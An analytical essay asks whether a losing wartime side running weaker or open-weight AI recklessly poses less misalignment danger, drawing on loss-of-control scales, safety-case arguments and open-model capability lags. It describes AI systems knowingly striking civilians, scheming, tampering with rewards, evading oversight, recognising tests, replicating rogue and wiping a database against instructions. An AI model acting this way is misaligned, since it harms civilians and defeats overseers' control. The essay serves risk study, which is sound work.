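# Whether reckless use of less capable AI poses a smaller misalignment danger

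## What would it mean for a desperate side's AI to be misaligned?

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues ends, or uses means, that its operators did not intend. Most discussion of the dangers concerns frontier models, the most capable at a given time, and the companies that build them. But in a war, a government, armed group or faction that expects to lose may run out of better options and hand decisions to an AI system it does not trust. Such a desperate side will rarely have the best AI. One argument for worrying less is that a weak system can neither escape its operators nor cause a catastrophe. Whether that is right depends on whose intentions count and how much harm one has in mind.

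### Why a losing side takes long shots

Political scientists call this behaviour gambling for resurrection. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, traced it to the way citizens judge their leaders. Citizens know less about a foreign war than the leader does, so they keep or dismiss the leader according to the result, however sensible the decision looked beforehand. A leader may then carry on a war that a well-informed public would end, because ending it now means losing office. Suppose a narrow defeat is worth −10 to the country, a total defeat −50 and a victory 20. The leader can accept the narrow defeat or try a plan with a one-in-five chance of victory and a four-in-five chance of total defeat. The plan is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 50 = −36 to the country, much worse than −10. But the leader loses office after either kind of defeat. If office is worth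 1 to the leader and removal 0, as in Goemans and Fey's *Risky but Rational* (2008), accepting defeat is worth 0 and the plan is worth 0.2, so the leader gambles.

Goemans and Fey apply this reasoning to Germany's decision on 9 January 1917 to let its submarines sink merchant ships without warning. The high command expected the campaign to bring the United States into the war, but believed Germany would lose without it. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed the plan as an all-or-nothing gamble. When he asked where Germany would stand if the admirals were mistaken, the Admiralty asked where he expected to stand by autumn without the submarines. This implied that the alternatives were poor, but gave no reason to think the plan would work.

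Not every losing leader behaves like this. In *War and Punishment* (2000), Goemans expects both democracies and dictatorships to cut their losses. He thinks the likely gamblers are mixed regimes, in which several groups compete for power and much of the population has no access to it. In a 2022 University of Rochester interview about the war in Ukraine, Goemans put Russia in this group, where leaders who lose wars have historically faced exile, prison or death. The payoffs also change if total defeat would bring the leader a much worse fate than narrow defeat, but Goemans and Fey leave that case for later work. Desperation therefore depends on what the decision-maker still has to lose, and a country can be losing badly without its leader being desperate.

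Germany's submarines attacked the ships their crews chose. The risk lay in how other countries would respond. An AI system adds another uncertainty, because it may not do what its own side wants.

### Misuse, accident and misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts harms from AI largely by who, if anyone, intended them. In misuse, a person instructs the system to cause harm. In a mistake, which others would call an accident, the system causes harm without knowing that its outputs will do so. The paper's example is an AI that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. "Knowingly" is used broadly here to include biases that a model learned in training, and it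 does not require the model to hide anything.

This scheme needs one change for wartime use. Shah and colleagues measure everything against the developer's intent, but a desperate actor will often run a model that somebody else built, perhaps an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. The developer might object to every strike the system carries out, and every strike would then count as misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) allows the relevant intentions to be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. When the worry is that a warring side will lose control of its AI, the operator's intentions are the natural standard, since the operator is the one who would lose control.

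Consider an army in retreat that puts an AI system in charge of its attack drones, with orders to stop enemy supplies from moving along a certain road. Overnight the drones destroy a line of buses full of refugees. There are three ways to read this:

- Misuse: the commander wanted the road empty of everyone, and worded the order accordingly.
- Accident: in the dark and the rain, the system took the buses for troop carriers.
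- Misalignment: the system identified the buses correctly and struck them anyway, because its training had rewarded it for every vehicle it stopped.

The wreckage looks the same in each case, so an investigator would begin with the commander's exact orders, the messages around them, and whether the strikes went on after news of the buses arrived. If the commander did not want the buses hit, the investigator would next check the system's records. A target label of "troop carrier" would suggest an accident, while "bus" would suggest misalignment. Because logs can be wrong or incomplete, a better test is for engineers to run the same system in simulation on the same road, but in clear daylight and with a plain instruction to spare civilians. If it now holds fire, they can vary the light and the instruction separately to find out whether the cause was poor vision or a badly worded order. If it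 still fires, the problem is what training taught it to pursue. Even this test is not conclusive, since leading models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, as Bengio and colleagues report.

An AI can be misaligned without being very capable. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fit its training but was not the one the researchers intended.

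The distinction between mistakes and misalignment matters because they have different remedies. Shah and colleagues list better capabilities among the remedies for mistakes, and a more capable system would have recognized the buses. Better vision would not stop a system that fires at buses on purpose, and might make it deadlier. A weak system could therefore pose less danger from misalignment and still do more harm overall, through accidents.

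Real cases will often be mixtures, as Shah and colleagues say of their own categories. A commander might order drones to destroy all traffic on one road, and the drones might attack four other roads as well. The deaths on the first road are misuse. If the system registered that the other four roads were outside its orders, the deaths there are misalignment. An estimate of misalignment danger should count only the likelihood and size of this second kind of harm, not harm the operator wanted.

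### Capability, propensity, affordances and permissions

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses four terms that help to explain how much damage a misaligned system could do.

Capability is what a system can do under ideal conditions, with suitable prompting and enough resources. Propensity is what it tends to do in actual use. The drone system may be able to tell a bus from a troop carrier and still tend to fire at both. Affordances are the resources and channels through which a deployed system can affect the world, such as a radio link to the drones or an internet connection. Permissions are the actions it is allowed to take without asking a person.

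Affordances and permissions are easy to confuse. Stix and colleagues give the example of a system that can access and read a social media site but isn't authorised to post. Another system might be authorised to post but have no connection to the site. Similarly, a drone system with a working weapons link but no permission to fire has to wait for an officer's approval. Once the officer grants standing permission, the system can strike a target before any of the people overseeing it know about the target.

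Capability and propensity are properties of the model, and changing them takes skill, data and computing power. Affordances and permissions come mostly from the operator, who can extend them quickly. Stix and colleagues focus their practical advice on limiting affordances and permissions, partly because researchers have not agreed which capabilities are dangerous or at what level. The risk also depends on the task, and is high for a military system that selects targets but low for one that only transliterates archive documents.

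Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a severe loss of control. The system must be capable enough, it must have a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has, or can gain, the opportunity to do so. The argument that a desperate side's AI is less dangerous assumes that the first condition isn't met. But desperation can make the third more likely, because a side with little left to lose has less reason to limit the system's access or authority.

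### How much control, and for how long?

"Loss of control" covers a very wide range of events. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events from public information, quotes a policy practitioner who called the term "poorly defined to date". The paper points out that even a chatbot that gets round a guardrail technically qualifies. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and judged only 12 concrete enough for a cost estimate. They rated those 12 on severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and on persistence, which is how hard the harm is to interrupt. Interrupting it includes both stopping the AI from doing more and stopping the process it has already set off.

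From this exercise they drew three degrees. The last column applies them to the drone example.

| Degree | What it covers | Dividing line | The drone example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion in economic losses | The army switches the system off the same night |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult and costly to contain, but possible | From $1.4 billion up to existential catastrophe | A neighbouring state enters the war over the attack, and both sides bomb cities |
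| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent harm, notably human extinction | Existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential | The wider war turns nuclear and humanity never recovers |

The lower line comes from a 2011 risk assessment in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. They found no accepted number for the upper line, and they put the top of their scale at $550 trillion for illustration. Of the 12 scenarios, eight fell in the bounded range, four (all extinction scenarios) fell in the strict range, and none was a deviation. They conclude that deviations, such as a coding agent wiping a company's database against explicit instructions, should not count as loss of control, though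 some may be early warnings of worse events.

They also warn that none of the boundaries is exact. The method uses a single cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so the chart cannot show that a harm is terrible but brief, or mild but permanent. Money is also a crude measure of severity, since by the $1.4 billion line the deaths of several dozen refugees count as a deviation. The top of the bounded range is almost 400,000 times its bottom, so a long regional blackout and a world war can both fall within it, and anyone who calls a danger "bounded" still has to say roughly how large it is.

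Even so, other work has adopted the scale. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) restates the three degrees and also separates active from passive loss of control. In the active form, AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight. In the passive form, people delegate important decisions to AI because they face competitive pressure and strongly trust its judgement. A desperate actor only partly fits the passive form, because it faces the pressure but lacks the trust. How much it delegates still determines how much a misaligned system can reach, though delegation is not itself misalignment.

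Two details of the scale complicate the case for reassurance. First, persistence includes the process that the AI set off, so switching off a weak system may be easy but achieve little, because the neighbouring state would still be at war. Second, not all of the strict cases require an AI that can outwit humanity. One example of existential catastrophe that Stix and colleagues give is a nuclear winter followed by a long collapse of agriculture, which people have been able to cause without AI for decades.

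### Smaller than what?

Calling the danger "smaller" requires a comparison. The cleanest one is with the same losing government, granting the same permissions and skipping the same safeguards, but using a frontier model. Any difference in danger is then due to capability alone. A comparison with a careful operator of a frontier model is harder to judge, because that operator has the stronger system but the desperate government has looser controls. This second comparison matters more to anyone deciding where to direct attention.

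The question has two parts. The first is how much the likelihood and size of unintended harm fall if a desperate actor has to use a weaker model with the same permissions and safeguards. The second is whether the remaining danger is smaller than the danger from a frontier model used carefully. Both parts need separate answers for bounded and strict loss of control.

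## Why might weaker AI make recklessness less dangerous?

A careless operator makes it easier for an AI system to get out of control, but does little to help the system succeed afterwards. The argument for worrying less about a desperate side builds on that difference. At its strongest it has five premises:

1. A desperate actor can usually obtain only AI that is weaker than the frontier.
2. To cause strict loss of control, a misaligned system must do more than escape its operator. It must gain power and hold on to it while governments, companies and everyone else try to stop it.
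3. This takes very high capability, which an operator cannot supply by granting permissions or dropping safeguards.
4. Models below the frontier lack that capability. Frontier models have it already or will get it first.
5. Careful operators can make it less likely that a frontier model escapes, but they cannot rule it out.

By this argument, a reckless user of weak AI adds less to the chance of strict loss of control than a careful user of frontier AI does. This holds even though the desperate side's system may be misaligned and may well escape. But the argument gives little reason to worry less about bounded loss of control, because a system can black out a region for weeks or help to start a war without gaining power over anybody.

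### Three ways capability adds to the danger

Much of the support for these premises comes from *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* (2025), a post by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on keeping control of AI systems that may be misaligned. Greenblatt separates three mechanisms.

One reason is that more capable AIs are more likely to be egregiously misaligned, which Greenblatt defines as strategically deceiving their developers and working against them. A system that can do a lot of reasoning without writing it in text that people can read is more likely to become misaligned in this way without anyone noticing or training the problem away. Greenblatt expects this hidden reasoning to improve as models do. A commenter on Greenblatt's post added that people can supervise a weak system better, both in training and in use, and so are less likely to teach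 it the wrong thing.

A model's weakness is reassuring only about deliberate deception. A drone system could knowingly fire on refugee buses without deceiving anyone. Nor does a model need to be highly capable to aim at looking successful, a plainer kind of misalignment that Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) attributes mainly to poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training.

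Operators also give less capable AIs less to do. When Greenblatt wrote, companies kept AI out of high-stakes work mostly because it wasn't good enough to be worth using there, and people checked its output wherever mistakes would be serious. Greenblatt expects companies to run powerful AIs autonomously, on a huge scale and with broad powers to act, because that will be very productive. Ordinary users give weak AI less opportunity to do harm, but a desperate government may put a mediocre system in charge of its air defences because its trained officers are dead, or because the front will collapse before anyone can find a better system.

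The last mechanism is that capable AIs can more easily gain power or undermine the people in charge. Greenblatt divides this into three tasks: doing damage from within the job the operator assigned, for example by slowly weakening computer security; escaping to run outside the operator's control; and taking over, which for Greenblatt means ending up with hard power over the world. Greenblatt notes that even if a company were maximally reckless and its AI escaped easily, the AI would still have to out-compete humanity to take over, which would be challenging.

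*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* (Andrew Dickson, 2025) recounts a crude test of whether weaker AI makes recklessness less dangerous. In April 2023, an anonymous developer set up an AI agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. Despite this extreme recklessness, no serious harm followed. The episode is weak evidence about the models a government could download today, because the agent was primitive and this was attempted misuse rather than misalignment. It does support the premise that an operator cannot make up for missing ability simply by removing limits.

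Greenblatt's point about takeover doesn't cover two dangers in a war. One is a catastrophe that leaves the AI with no power, such as a nuclear exchange that a weak system helped to provoke. The other is power that people hand over willingly. Greenblatt distinguishes affordances that people intend to give an AI from power it gains against its makers' wishes. A commenter objected that a clever middle manager who always cooperates could still gain increasing power over a passive chief executive. A failing war cabinet could lose power in the same way to an AI system that never tried to escape, although the system would still need considerable ability to use that power well.

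### How steeply the danger rises

Greenblatt also quantifies the danger at three levels of capability, measured by how much the AI speeds up AI research and development.

| What the AI can do | Estimated risk, as a chance of AI takeover | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI research and development three times as fast | 0.25% | 1 in 400 |
| Make it ten times as fast | 5% | 1 in 20 |
| Just manage to do all of it, so that people no longer add much | 25% | 1 in 4 |

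Each percentage is the straightforward chance of AI takeover that Greenblatt would consider about as bad as the misalignment risks at that level. For the first level, it is 0.25%. The estimates assume that the risk is "basically unmitigated", meaning that the company takes whatever precautions are useful for other reasons but makes no special effort against egregious misalignment that isn't obvious. Greenblatt calls the numbers very uncertain and sensitive to the details of the systems.

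Taken at face value, these figures support the argument. The risk grows a hundredfold between the first row and the last, so an AI too weak to reach the first row should pose a small risk of takeover even if its operator is careless. Greenblatt also expects egregious misalignment to become plausible, with a chance above 5%, substantially before the overall risk is more than 3% as bad as a takeover. Between those points, an AI might want to work against its developers but be unlikely to succeed. Greenblatt is less confident of this order if models keep reasoning in text that people can read. In that case, egregious misalignment might not become plausible until capability is already very high, which would be further reason to think weak models pose little risk.

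However, reckless use of a weaker model can still be more dangerous than careful use of the best one. Suppose the best AI can do all AI research and a desperate government has a model one row behind it in the same table. Without mitigation, the government's model would carry a 5% risk and the best AI a 25% risk. If a careful company with the best AI could cut its risk to a tenth, to 2.5%, the government would pose the greater danger. The argument therefore requires a model too weak to take over, which depends on what the model can do rather than on how far it lags behind the frontier.

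The estimates don't fully apply to a war either. A company that ignores misalignment will probably still protect its servers and fix products that misbehave, since both are good for business, but a government that expects to fall within weeks may do neither.

### Arguing that an AI is simply unable

Developers can already argue formally that a model is too weak to be dangerous by making a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts such arguments into four kinds and illustrates them with reasons to believe a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who can't walk yet (inability), may be in jail (control), or may be committed to obeying the law (trustworthiness). Or the owner may rely on a security firm's word that the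 diamond is safe, as a developer might rely on a credible AI adviser (deference).

Only the inability argument, that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, is meant to hold whatever the operator does. A desperate side can switch off monitoring or retrain a well-behaved model to behave differently, but removing safeguards doesn't give a model abilities it lacks. Clymer and colleagues therefore require an inability argument to work even if the developer publishes the model and removes every restriction.

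To make such an argument, a team of testers first lists the ways an unrestricted model or its user could cause a catastrophe. Attempting these would be dangerous, so the testers design safer tasks that any model capable of the real plan should be able to do. For a model that might support itself on the internet, one such task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid jobs. They then train the model on human demonstrations of the tasks, in case it has abilities that ordinary prompting does not bring out. If it still fails, they must also show that this training would have revealed the ability, that the model won't acquire it during deployment, and that they are about as good as the model and its users at thinking of dangerous plans.

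Clymer and colleagues think these arguments can be strong when the margin of safety is wide, as it was with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but are weak for very capable systems. An AI that could do half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

A wide margin matters even more once a model's weights are public. A developer who keeps the weights private can watch for new abilities and withdraw the model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, and its abilities may grow after release. A commenter on Dickson's post gave the example of Meta's Llama-3-405B, released in July 2024. By February 2025, a method existed for cheaply turning it into a model that reasons at length, using only about a thousand worked examples, so tests at release would have missed this ability.

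METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used similar reasoning about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR regards two abilities as precursors of takeover: making AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and rogue replication, in which an AI acquires and keeps the resources to run independently of people and evades shutdown. If models have neither ability, METR considers the risk of takeover probably low. It found that the model succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 42 minutes. METR's deliberately aggressive projection was that this figure would rise to at most 13 hours and 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026. METR thought even 20 hours would be too low for either precursor, partly because agents that could solve hour-long programming problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

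That projection expired in the spring of 2026, and METR had warned that a breakthrough could make it wrong. METR also did not rule out AI agents sabotaging institutions that rely on them heavily. A government that has handed much of its war effort to AI agents would be one of those institutions.

More recent assessments give the inability claim some support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, judged current capabilities insufficient for a loss of control, though it relied on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published six months earlier. It also noted that people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems.

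The experimental evidence is thinner than that judgement might suggest. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* grades 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. It rates loss of control "weakly plausible" and autonomous replication "speculative", the latter because the two studies of replication had conflicting results. These ratings describe the quality of the evidence, not the probability of either outcome. An argument from inability needs good evidence that models cannot replicate, not just a lack of good evidence that they can.

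### When inability depends on someone watching

Some inability arguments also rely on oversight, which makes them much less useful for a reckless operator. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. To do so, a model would need both situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances that it can act on, and the stealth of the most skilled humans. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini did not have both. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked safety case for a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5, which states that the stealth requirement depends on the agent being under human-designed oversight. A system needs stealth only to evade oversight, so if a desperate government stops watching, even a clumsy system can do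 things that would otherwise have been caught.

Even with oversight, it is doubtful that an AI would need stealth to cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of severe harm that required no stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and led to losses of over $460 million. The reviewers argue that access to a privileged system and the failure of ordinary checks were what mattered in both cases.

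Nobody intended the Knight Capital or CrowdStrike failures, and neither involved a misaligned AI. Knight Capital's losses fell short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the losses from CrowdStrike's faulty update exceeded both that and the $1.4 billion threshold for bounded loss of control. The CrowdStrike case is therefore a good reason to doubt that a system needs great skill to cause bounded harm. It is much weaker evidence about takeover, because a faulty update doesn't resist engineers' attempts to remove it.

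Inability arguments are also becoming harder to make for the most capable models. According to the worked safety case for the coding agent, any future version will probably drop the inability part. Developers of the best models will then have to rely on control or trustworthiness. Inability arguments may hold for longer for weaker models, but once they fail, those models would need control measures too, and a desperate side could run them without any.

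### Is loss of control mainly a problem for leading laboratories?

Many researchers focus on models inside the leading laboratories because those models are more capable than the rest. In August 2024 Dickson visited Constellation, a research centre, and asked several researchers who work on controlling AI why they did this when powerful open models were spreading. The most common answer was that the laboratories would stay far enough ahead for dangerous abilities to appear there first, which would give the world time to deal with open models. Dickson calls this the view that loss of control is "mainly a labs problem". It assumes that laboratories would stop releasing open models once the danger became clear, or that somebody would make them stop.

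Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) gives a recent version of this argument. The author estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of open ones. If the closed models are aligned and open ones turn out to be dangerous, the closed models will have six months to warn people and prepare. The author admits that nobody yet knows how to align AI, so the argument depends on the laboratories solving that problem.

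Dickson has four objections:

- A laboratory might not report what it found. Anthropic had probably made the strongest promises about disclosure, but they covered models it had deployed and not models still in development.
- Researchers do not agree on what would count as a serious warning. When experiments showed leading models scheming or tampering with their own rewards, experts disagreed about whether to worry, and senior policymakers showed almost no concern.
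- Other developers might go on releasing open models anyway, and a single powerful one would create roughly the same worldwide risk as many.
- Governments have not committed themselves to stopping them. SB-1047, a California bill with fairly modest provisions on open models, met fierce opposition from the industry.

Dickson thinks even a determined government would struggle to make restrictions work. They would have to apply worldwide, since developers could otherwise move abroad, and take effect before open models caught up. Leaks could also undermine them. When Meta shared the weights of a Llama model with selected researchers in 2023, the files were on a public forum within a week.

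Later events fit the objection about other developers. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026 Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies signed an open letter in favour of open-weight AI, although the industry expected such models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. The author still expects governments to act quickly after the first serious attack, except if it comes from a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready. A weak AI is more likely to act too early and fail, which would give some warning, though people might not recognise the warning in the middle of a war.

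Dickson's objections concern what happens after frontier models become dangerous, and whether anyone would use the time before open models catch up to keep similar models away from reckless users. None of them implies that a weak model could take over. If Dickson is right, the argument about weak AI may be sound for now but fail as soon as open models become that capable.

A control researcher replied to Dickson that studying methods for careful developers doesn't mean believing that every developer will be careful. The researcher also thought that well-controlled AIs could help defend against uncontrolled ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, suggested that by 2028 far stronger systems might find and stop anyone using an open model for terrorism, though he didn't claim to be confident. Dickson answered in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the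 Near-Future Risks* (2026) that this would require worldwide surveillance, which no country could impose alone.

A desperate government also falls outside the two groups Dickson considers. The first is states and laboratories in an arms race, which Dickson expects to keep at least some basic precautions because they have the money and the motive. The second, which worries Dickson more, is individuals and organisations building on open models. A state that is losing a war may have the money and staff to deploy an open model widely, but little reason left to be careful.

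### Putting numbers on the argument

One way to combine the premises is to model the risk of strict loss of control from one user as the chance that the AI is misaligned, times the chance that a misaligned AI escapes, times the chance that an escaped AI causes the catastrophe. The figures below are illustrative.

| User | Misaligned | Escapes | Catastrophe after escape | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
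| Careful user of frontier AI | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Reckless user of frontier AI | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 in 200 |
| Reckless user of weak AI | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 1 in 200,000 |

With these numbers, a desperate government is a thousand times less dangerous with weak AI than it would be with frontier AI. It is also 20 times less dangerous than the careful user, even though its AI is 50 times as likely to escape. The example assumes that weak and frontier AI are equally likely to be misaligned. If Greenblatt is right that hidden scheming becomes more likely with capability, this assumption understates how dangerous frontier AI is relative to weak AI.

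The result depends mostly on the 0.0001 chance that the weak AI causes a catastrophe after escaping, which is also the number we know least about. If that chance rises to 0.002, or 1 in 500, the reckless user's total becomes 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.0001, the same as the careful user's. Above that, the reckless user poses the greater danger. Recklessness makes escape 50 times as likely here, so it is less dangerous overall only if the weak AI is more than 50 times less likely than the frontier AI to cause a catastrophe once it escapes.

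A gap that large is plausible for takeover while weak models remain well short of the ability required, but much less plausible for bounded harm. Suppose an escaped frontier AI has a 0.5 chance of causing more than $1.4 billion in damage and an escaped weak AI has a 0.02 chance. The careful user's risk is then 1 in 2,000 and the reckless user's is 1 in 1,000. The calculation also leaves out harm that a system does without escaping, while still in its assigned job.

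The total risk also depends on the number of users. If each reckless user of weak AI adds a separate 1 in 200,000 chance of takeover, 20 of them together are about as dangerous as one careful user of frontier AI, and 200 are about ten times as dangerous. The risks from several careful users would add up in the same way.

Adding up the risks is right only if each escape has an independent chance of success, perhaps because success depends on which computers the AI happens to reach. The 0.0001 might instead reflect uncertainty about whether this model could take over at all. If it can't, a thousand escapes will fail just as one would. On that reading, if everyone runs the same open-weight model, the total risk never exceeds 0.1 × 0.0001, or 1 in 100,000, however many people use it, which is still only a tenth of the careful user's risk.

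## How weak is the AI within a desperate side's reach, and for how long?

The argument from inability holds only if the AI is weak in absolute terms, not merely weaker than frontier AI. North Korea's nuclear weapons are decades behind America's, but one of them could still destroy a city.

Open-weight models are the best guide to what a desperate side can get, because nobody can cut off a model that is already on a government's own computers. A government can also pay to use a closed model over the internet, but the company that runs it can end the service. If the losing government has a leading laboratory on its territory, it could seize the laboratory's models and would not be limited to less capable AI.

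### How a fixed lag becomes an arrival date

Suppose open models always stay six months behind closed ones. An open model can then do in July whatever a closed model first managed in January. Open models still pass every threshold that closed models pass, but six months later.

OpenAI uses an absolute threshold of this kind for cybersecurity. One way for a model to count as "Critical" is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. At the start of September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws without human oversight under the right conditions. If closed models crossed the threshold then, a constant lag gives these dates for open models:

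| Lag behind closed models | Open models cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 4 months | January 2027 |
| 7 months | April 2027 |
| 10 months | July 2027 |

These lags roughly span the current estimates, so choosing a different estimate changes the date by only about six months. Many wars last longer than that, so a side that starts a two-year war with AI too weak to be dangerous may have much stronger AI by the time it is losing.

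The same calculation applies to the ability to take over from humanity, except that nobody knows when closed models will first have it. If they first had it in January 2030 and open models lagged by seven months, open models would have it in August.

### How far behind are open models now?

Open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch combines scores on many benchmarks into a single index. For each day in that period, its researchers took the open model with the highest score and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. They counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed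 model if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule is generous to open models, and the average lag rises to six months if the open model's estimated score must be higher.

Other groups have used different tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), used hacking tests, while AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, tested both hacking and general ability. Both institutes examined GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch AI index of hacking ability to place its successor, GLM-5.3. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* compared models by how long their hacking tasks take human experts. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, and yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source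 AI?* (2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Measurement | Abilities compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
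| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on long attacks |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GLM-5 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, and Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models do this more aggressively. That would explain why the lag is longer on private benchmarks, which are probably a better guide to how a model would handle an unfamiliar task in a war. Epoch AI warns that leading companies don't always release their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

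An older estimate of the lag, about one year with a range of 5 to 22 months, still circulates. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* relied on it in early 2025 and took it from Epoch AI, which has since published much shorter estimates. Epoch AI's later work found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. That span includes part of the period behind the one-year figure, so a change of method must explain some of the drop, and the drop doesn't mean that open models have been catching up steadily. AISI did find that the lag in hacking narrowed, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026.

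All these measurements compare an open model with a closed one that it has already matched, so they cannot show how long open models will take to match today's best. On yaroslavvb's index, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60. AISI likewise warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

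One of the models behind that jump was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without help. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 was also strong at this. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. The two models also may not be equally good at it. Counting Barry's lag of six to seven months back from GLM-5.3's release in August would put it level with closed models from before Mythos Preview.

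Experiments on real software give a better idea of what GLM-5.3 can do in absolute terms. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave it security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model used the fixes to work out the flaws and build a web page that could steal a file from anyone who visited it. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each, though for the most recent versions it also needed a second flaw that nobody had published. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on them. These results put this open model well short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, but it is not weak by ordinary standards.

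### What the frontier gained in one lag

AISI's tests on simulated company networks show how much can change in about seven months. One network, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. An attack on it takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. According to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later tested GLM-5.2, an open model, which kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

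AISI then built a much harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI expected it to last much longer than it did. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts when AISI tested it in November, and that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429.

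With a seven-month lag, an open model would match Mythos Preview's April result in November. By then, closed models had gone from sometimes breaking into a weakly defended network to always breaking into a hardened one. This supports the claim that a desperate side's AI will be far less capable than the best. It also suggests that open models could break into a network like Zero Energy by the middle of 2027.

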